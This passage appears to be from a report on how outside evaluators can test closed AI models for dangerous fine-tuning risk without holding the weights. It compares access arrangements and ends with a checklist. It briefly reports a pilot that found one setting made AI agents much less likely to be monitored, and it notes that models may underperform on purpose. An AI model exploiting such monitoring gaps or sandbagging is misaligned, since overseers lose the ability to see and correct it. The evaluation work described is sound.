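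A developer that runs its own fine-tuning test also creates this dangerous model, so refusing outside testers removes only part of the risk. Outside testers may add few people to the developer's own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that visiting evaluators could in some respects threaten trade secrets less than employees do, if their contracts temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. Employees may be able to join one immediately.

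Testers also need to keep their questions private from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that research on outside access has mostly dealt with developers' security and has often overlooked evaluators' privacy. If a developer can read a tester's questions, those questions may end up in the training data of its next model, even by accident, which would make that model's score on them less meaningful.

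### Four ways to test without handing over the weights

| Arrangement | What the tester can verify | What the tester must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning interface | The training data, the chosen settings and the trained model's answers | That the interface trains the right model, as requested and without screening |
| Work on the developer's premises | All of that, plus training logs, code and saved checkpoints, if the developer opens them | That staff have shown everything relevant |
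| Training by the developer to the tester's specification | The trained model's scores on the tester's own questions | That the developer followed the specification and trained the model well |
| Outside review of the developer's test | Whether the method is sound and the conclusion follows from the evidence | The scores, and the completeness of the evidence |

**A private fine-tuning interface** would work like a commercial fine-tuning service, but without the screening and with stronger training methods. Testers can check some of the steps they can't see. For example, they can include invented facts in the training data, then test whether the trained model can answer questions about them. They can also compare the model's scores before fine-tuning with published ones, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, because a provider may unintentionally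 serve a weakened version.

This arrangement gives testers the most freedom to try their own ideas remotely. It suits those who already know how to train large models, and there may not be many of them. The developer can also see the training data, so testers should keep their final evaluation questions out of that data and ask the developer not to store their prompts. OpenAI already offers outside testers "zero-data retention" where they need it.

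**Working on the developer's premises** can reveal problems that testers would miss through an interface. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe a March 2026 pilot in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting could make an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A fine-tuning test could have a similar fault, such as a forgotten setting that limits how much the model learns, and someone who sees only the trained model's answers might never suspect it.

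Security is often better on site too, since visitors can use the company's computers in a locked room instead of connecting over the internet. But visitors are likely to overhear things that have nothing to do with the test, and they depend on their hosts for access. When METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face breach, they couldn't query the model involved. They also had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, and the AI help for this cost roughly $400,000.

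Neither visit involved fine-tuning a model to measure its dangerous capabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want such visits to start by examining how internal agents are monitored, how their actions are limited, and whether models behave as intended. Such visits are new, and a fine-tuning test would extend what they cover.

When **the developer trains the model to the tester's specification**, the tester decides which attacker to imitate, what the training data should cover, how much computing power to use and when to stop. The developer's engineers do the training, and the tester evaluates the result. The tester only needs to prompt the trained model, which is AL1 model access, so an outsider can investigate a question about fine-tuning without any training rights.

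The weakness of this arrangement is that the people doing the training work for a company that would usually prefer a low score. They could follow the specification exactly and still train the model badly, deliberately or not. The tester can require the usual checks for weak training, using a harmless skill and checkpoints from throughout the run. The developer should agree beforehand to a second run if the score is still rising at the end of the first.

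**Outside review of the developer's own test** takes the fewest resources, and METR took part in such a review for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review instead of a repeat test because the training was resource-intensive and needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. OpenAI hopes to use reviews in other cases where outsiders can't practically run the test.

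That explanation is partly reasonable, since a small nonprofit probably couldn't have matched OpenAI's training. But OpenAI could have trained the model to an outsider's specification, or let an outsider test the fine-tuned version with private questions. Neither would have required the outsider to have the computing power to train the model itself.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. A review of methods can add expertise and help confirm that a claim is reasonable, but it can't provide an independent measurement, because every score comes from the developer.

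For most closed models, outside testers probably get the most useful evidence for the effort if the developer trains the model to their specification and it is then evaluated on their private questions. Having testers work on site is worth the extra effort if the result is close to a threshold, since a small fault in the training could then change the conclusion. A review alone is enough to improve a test, but a developer shouldn't present it as independent evidence that a thief couldn't make the model dangerous.

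### What outside testers receive now

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers versions of its models that are public or ready for release, and it gives deeper access when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering, which can show whether it is underperforming on purpose. A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only version and judged how much it would help a novice.

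OpenAI's account mentions fine-tuning only for gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned itself. The company's 2026 playbook gives extensive advice on getting the best from a model through scaffolds, tools and budgets, but doesn't suggest training the model. For example, OpenAI asks testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, so that a poor scaffold doesn't lower the models' performance.

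In most outside evaluations in 2026, testers prompted a checkpoint through an API, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. METR and SecureBio have had helpful-only or railfree versions, and METR has also tested models that companies were using only internally. None of these arrangements includes the fine-tuning access testers would need to imitate a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model.

Outside testers have also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK's institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. A week is enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or get far with a fine-tuning test.

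Developers don't always show outside testers their internal test results. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI gave it a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones. The statement had some value, but METR couldn't tell from it how close the internal results were to a threshold.

OpenAI's outside testers, including METR in its work on gpt-oss, sign nondisclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, a model version's outputs are confidential if that version isn't public when the tester wants to publish. A maliciously fine-tuned version should never become public, so a tester would need OpenAI's approval to describe its answers even after the ordinary model went on sale. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. That removes one source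 of pressure on testers, but they still need OpenAI's approval to publish.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a better rule for visits to a developer's premises that would also suit fine-tuning tests. The developer could remove sensitive details from the evaluator's report for narrowly defined reasons, but the evaluator would control the rest of the text and say whether any removal affected the conclusions.

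Outside testers may soon get better access. Since METR's pilot, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised them access similar to an employee's. Employees at both companies can presumably fine-tune models, so these promises could cover a malicious fine-tuning test if evaluators ask for one and the contracts allow it.

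### A checklist for judging the access

Someone reading an outside tester's report can ask:

- Does the claim concern ordinary users, people who defeat the safeguards, fine-tuning customers, or anyone who holds the weights?
- Which version of the model did the tester have, and did the tester measure how often it refused?
- If the claim covers fine-tuning, who did the training, by what method and to whose specification?
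- Did the computing budget and the time available come close to what the assumed attacker would have?
- Had the scores stopped rising when the test ended?
- Which results did the tester produce, and which came from the developer?
- Could the developer block or edit the report, and does the tester say whether any cuts affected the conclusions?
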